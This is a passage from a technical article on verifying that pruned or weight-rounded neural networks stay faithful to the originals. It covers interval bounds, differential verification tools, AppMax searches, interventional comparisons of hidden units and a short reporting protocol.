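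Some indirect evidence suggests that such searches help. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) compared tools that check whether a pruned network stays close to the original. On a set of MNIST tasks, the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples, while the team's own tool, VeryDiff, found 62. The team suspects that α,β-CROWN found more because it includes methods for attacking networks with altered inputs.

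A search for inputs on which the original and simplified networks disagree can miss ones that exist, because it can get stuck where every small change to the input brings the two outputs closer together. Any input it does find may also be one that nobody would ever give the network, such as an image full of noise.

### Bounds for a whole region of inputs

To prove that no input in a region causes a large change, we can use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Finding the range of each network's output and subtracting works badly, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of 2.1x and 2x, with x between -1 and 1. The two ranges are [-2.1, 2.1] and [-2, 2], and subtracting them gives [-4.1, 4.1], but the true difference is 0.1x, which is always within [-0.1, 0.1].

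It is better to track the difference itself from layer to layer. If x is a value in the original network, x' is the matching value in the simplified one, and w and w' are the weights applied to them, then

```
w'x' - wx = w'(x' - x) + (w' - w)x
```

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of changing this weight. For 2.1x and 2x, the first term is 0 and the second is -0.1x, which gives the correct range.

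The bounds still become loose with depth. Šíma and Vidnerová, in *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*, rounded an MNIST classifier with layers of 2,000, 1,000 and 10 units to 16 bits per weight. They then calculated how far rounding could move each unit:

| Layer | Widest range for one unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | -0.014 to 0.016 |
| 2 | -2.63 to 2.66 |
| 3 | -84.9 to 85.2 |

On real images, the combined error in the ten final scores never exceeded 0.033. The bounds are much larger because they allow for every error taking its worst value at once, but in practice many errors cancel.

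Šíma and Vidnerová also prove that finding the true maximum error is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks, so no known method can find it quickly for every network.

### The largest error around each data point

An alternative, AppMax, looks for the largest error near known inputs. This works because a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay on.

Take the pair (1, 2) in the a-and-b network, and let a and b be any numbers from 0 to 3, not just whole ones. At this point h1 is off and h2 is on in both networks, and the same is true wherever a is smaller than b. In that whole triangle, the original's y minus the rounded network's is

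```
0.0353a - 0.0099b
```

A linear formula reaches its largest and smallest values at the corners of the region. Here the error is 0 at (0, 0), -0.030 at (0, 3) and 0.076 at (3, 3). The largest error in the region is therefore about five times the error at (1, 2), which is 0.016.

With hundreds of inputs, the region has too many corners to list, but a linear program can find the best one without checking them all. AppMax solves one linear program for each data point.

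These are the results for the same MNIST classifier, based on 10,000 images. Each error is the sum of the changes in the ten scores:

| Bits per weight | Accuracy | Largest error on the images | Largest error in the regions around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.30% | 0.025 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 98.30% | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 98.30% | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 98.30% | 40.4 | 85.6 |
| 4 | 24.85% | 301 | 479 |

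From 16 bits to 6, the largest error grew about 900 times while accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places.

AppMax can miss larger errors because it searches only regions that contain a data point. In the a-and-b network, a different set of units is on in the thin wedge where a is up to 2.5% larger than b. None of the sixteen pairs lies in that wedge, so AppMax doesn't search it. AppMax therefore gives a lower limit on the true maximum error, while interval arithmetic gives an upper limit. For the 16-bit classifier, AppMax found an error of 0.099 when run on all 70,000 MNIST images, while the interval bounds for the ten scores add up to at least 586.

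In a convolutional network with many more units, the regions were smaller, and searching them raised the largest error only from 0.0135 to 0.0148. Each image took about 250 seconds, compared with 8 for the simpler network.

Šíma and Vidnerová also searched the regions for points where rounding changes the answer. At 16 bits, they list the share of 5,000 images with such a point nearby as 0.91. The column is labelled "percentage", but the figure must mean 91%, since 0.91% of 5,000 would be 45.5 images. The share was nearly the same at 4 bits, so it is a poor measure of damage. The original network was more confident at the points found for 4-bit rounding than at those found for 16-bit rounding. At 16 bits, it gave the two competing digits an average probability of 0.28 each, a tie. At 4 bits, it gave its own answer 0.57 and the rounded network's answer 0.16.

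### Differential verification

Differential verification tools try to prove that two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other for every input in a region. ReluDiff pairs each unit with its counterpart in the other network and tracks the range of their difference. If the range at the output is within ε, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool tests some inputs for a counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the region into smaller ones and tries again. Splitting helps because fewer units switch between on and off within a smaller region. The process can run out of time without an answer.

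In one example, Paulsen and colleagues rounded a small network's weights to whole numbers and bounded the difference between the original and rounded networks' outputs. Analysing the networks separately gave a range of -25.76 to 22.93, while the first pass of their tool ReluDiff, which analyses them together, gave -0.53 to 6.81. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 test properties. No other tool proved more than 413, and the older tools the researchers tried could not prove that a network is equivalent to itself.

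*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened the approximations for units that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. VeryDiff instead writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between -1 and 1, a form called a zonotope. Because both networks share the unknowns that describe the input, common terms cancel when one network's values are subtracted from the other's. In a small example from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), analysing the networks separately bounds their difference by [-1, 1], while tracking the difference directly gives [0, 0] and proves the networks equal. On the MNIST tasks where VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples, it proved 352 pairs close, twice as many as α,β-CROWN.

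Tracking differences did not help VeryDiff prove that two networks always give the same answer. Any large region is likely to contain near ties, and there even a tiny difference can change the winner. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same answer only where the original network is confident. If it gives its answer a probability of at least 0.9, that answer's score is ahead of every other by at least

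```
ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2
```

By the margin bound, the answer then stays the same if every score changes by less than 1.1. With this weaker requirement, VeryDiff proved 77 cases on networks that classify particle collisions, and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

The requirement can also be relaxed by allowing a few exceptions. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, certify that the outputs stay within ε for a chosen share of the inputs in a region, such as 99.99%. Their method also handles networks with whole units removed, by replacing each removed unit with one that always outputs 0. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 units, or about 23 million weights. After 10% pruning, 30 pixels could each change by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 when the guarantee had to cover every input. These networks are large for this kind of proof, but all the other pixels had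 to stay fixed.

### Solvers for rounded networks

Networks simplified for small devices usually have rounded hidden values as well as rounded weights, and they cap values that are too large. *QEBVerif* (2022) checks such networks in two stages. It first calculates bounds on the difference between the original and simplified networks' outputs. If these are too loose to show that the error is below ε, it uses a mixed-integer solver, the kind of program that Serra and colleagues used to find removable units, to search for an input whose error is at least ε. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the error is below ε.

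The bounds alone settled 60% of the tasks, and adding the solver raised this to 89%, with a limit of one hour per task. The largest network in the solver tests had two layers of 512 units and about 670,000 parameters. For a network with about 4 million parameters, the researchers used only the bounds, which proved 27 of 150 tasks at 8 bits. Within each region, pixels could change by at most 3 of 255 grey levels. The property covers only the score of the original answer, so a proof doesn't guarantee that this answer still has the highest score. *CEG4N* (2022) checks the answers themselves, also by looking for a counterexample.

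*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network when checking the compressed one. This works better after rounding, which mostly leaves the same units on, than after pruning. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) tested zonotopes on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. For the two smallest regions, a version with added constraints gave bounds 70% to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's first stage, but QEBVerif's were narrower for larger regions.

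Most of these tools are for networks without loops, but a recurrent ReLU network that reads a fixed number of items can be rewritten as one, with a layer for each step. ARC's 432-weight network would become ten layers of 16 units, which is small enough to try the tools on, though bounds tend to loosen over that many layers.

### Checking that the networks work the same way

Even a proof of equal outputs doesn't show that two networks compute them in the same way. Here is another network for comparing a and b:

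```
k1 = ReLU(a - b)
k2 = ReLU(a)
k3 = ReLU(b)

y  = 2*k1 - k2 + k3
```

The simplified network gives exactly the same output as the rounded network for all non-negative numbers, but it has no unit that detects when b is larger.

One internal check is to compare the networks' hidden values, after allowing for reordering and rescaling. At (3, 1), the original's h1 is 0.99, or 1.98 after rescaling, which is close to the rounded network's h1 of 2. The original's h2 also has a match in the rounded network, but not in the alternative network.

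Another check is to make the same change inside each network and compare the effects. This table shows what happens to y when we change the unit that computes a - b:

| Network | (3, 1), no change | (3, 1), unit set to 0 | (1, 3), unit set to its value at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 0.00 | 4.01 |
| Rounded | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Alternative | 2 | -2 | 6 |

Unlike the alternative, the rounded network responds in the same way as the original. This is evidence of its faithfulness that comparing ordinary outputs could not provide.

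Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues turn these ideas into four tests in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024). They trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be true. They propose that it first reads the formula's clauses and then tries the possible assignments of true and false. Testing such an explanation requires translating hidden values into symbols, such as "this clause contains x1", and translating symbols back into hidden values.

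| | Compare hidden values | Swap in the explanation's result and compare answers |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Does this step give the right symbols when it starts from the network's own values? | Does the network's answer survive if the explanation does this step? |
| All steps so far | Does the explanation give the right symbols when it starts from the input? | Does the answer survive if the explanation does everything up to here? |

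The bottom row matters because errors can add up. If each of four steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, each step is right on 99% of them, but the whole explanation may be wrong on 4%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence for their account of modular addition covers only individual steps.

The translations need to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the symbols itself, making the hidden values seem to match even if the network never computed those symbols. The tests also use sampled inputs, so their results have the same limits as any sample. ARC's mechanistic estimates set a stricter standard because they have to be deduced from the weights.

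### A short protocol

1. Before changing any weights, write down the range of inputs and the grade of sameness the simplified network has to meet.
2. Set aside test inputs that play no part in choosing thresholds, learning masks or retraining. Include near ties, rare classes, and the longest or largest inputs in the range.
3. Log every change, including any retraining. After each one, compare the result with the original network, not with the previous version.
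4. Run every input if possible. Otherwise, test a random sample and search for disagreements, and use region bounds where someone needs a guarantee.
5. Before claiming that the simplified network explains the original, compare their hidden values and their responses to the same interventions.
6. Report the agreement rate beside the accuracy, with the number of inputs, where they came from and any known disagreements.

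For the rounded a-and-b network, the report could read: "Accuracy and agreement are both 100% on the 16 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 3. The largest change in y is 0.076. The networks are known to disagree at (20, 20), which is outside this range."
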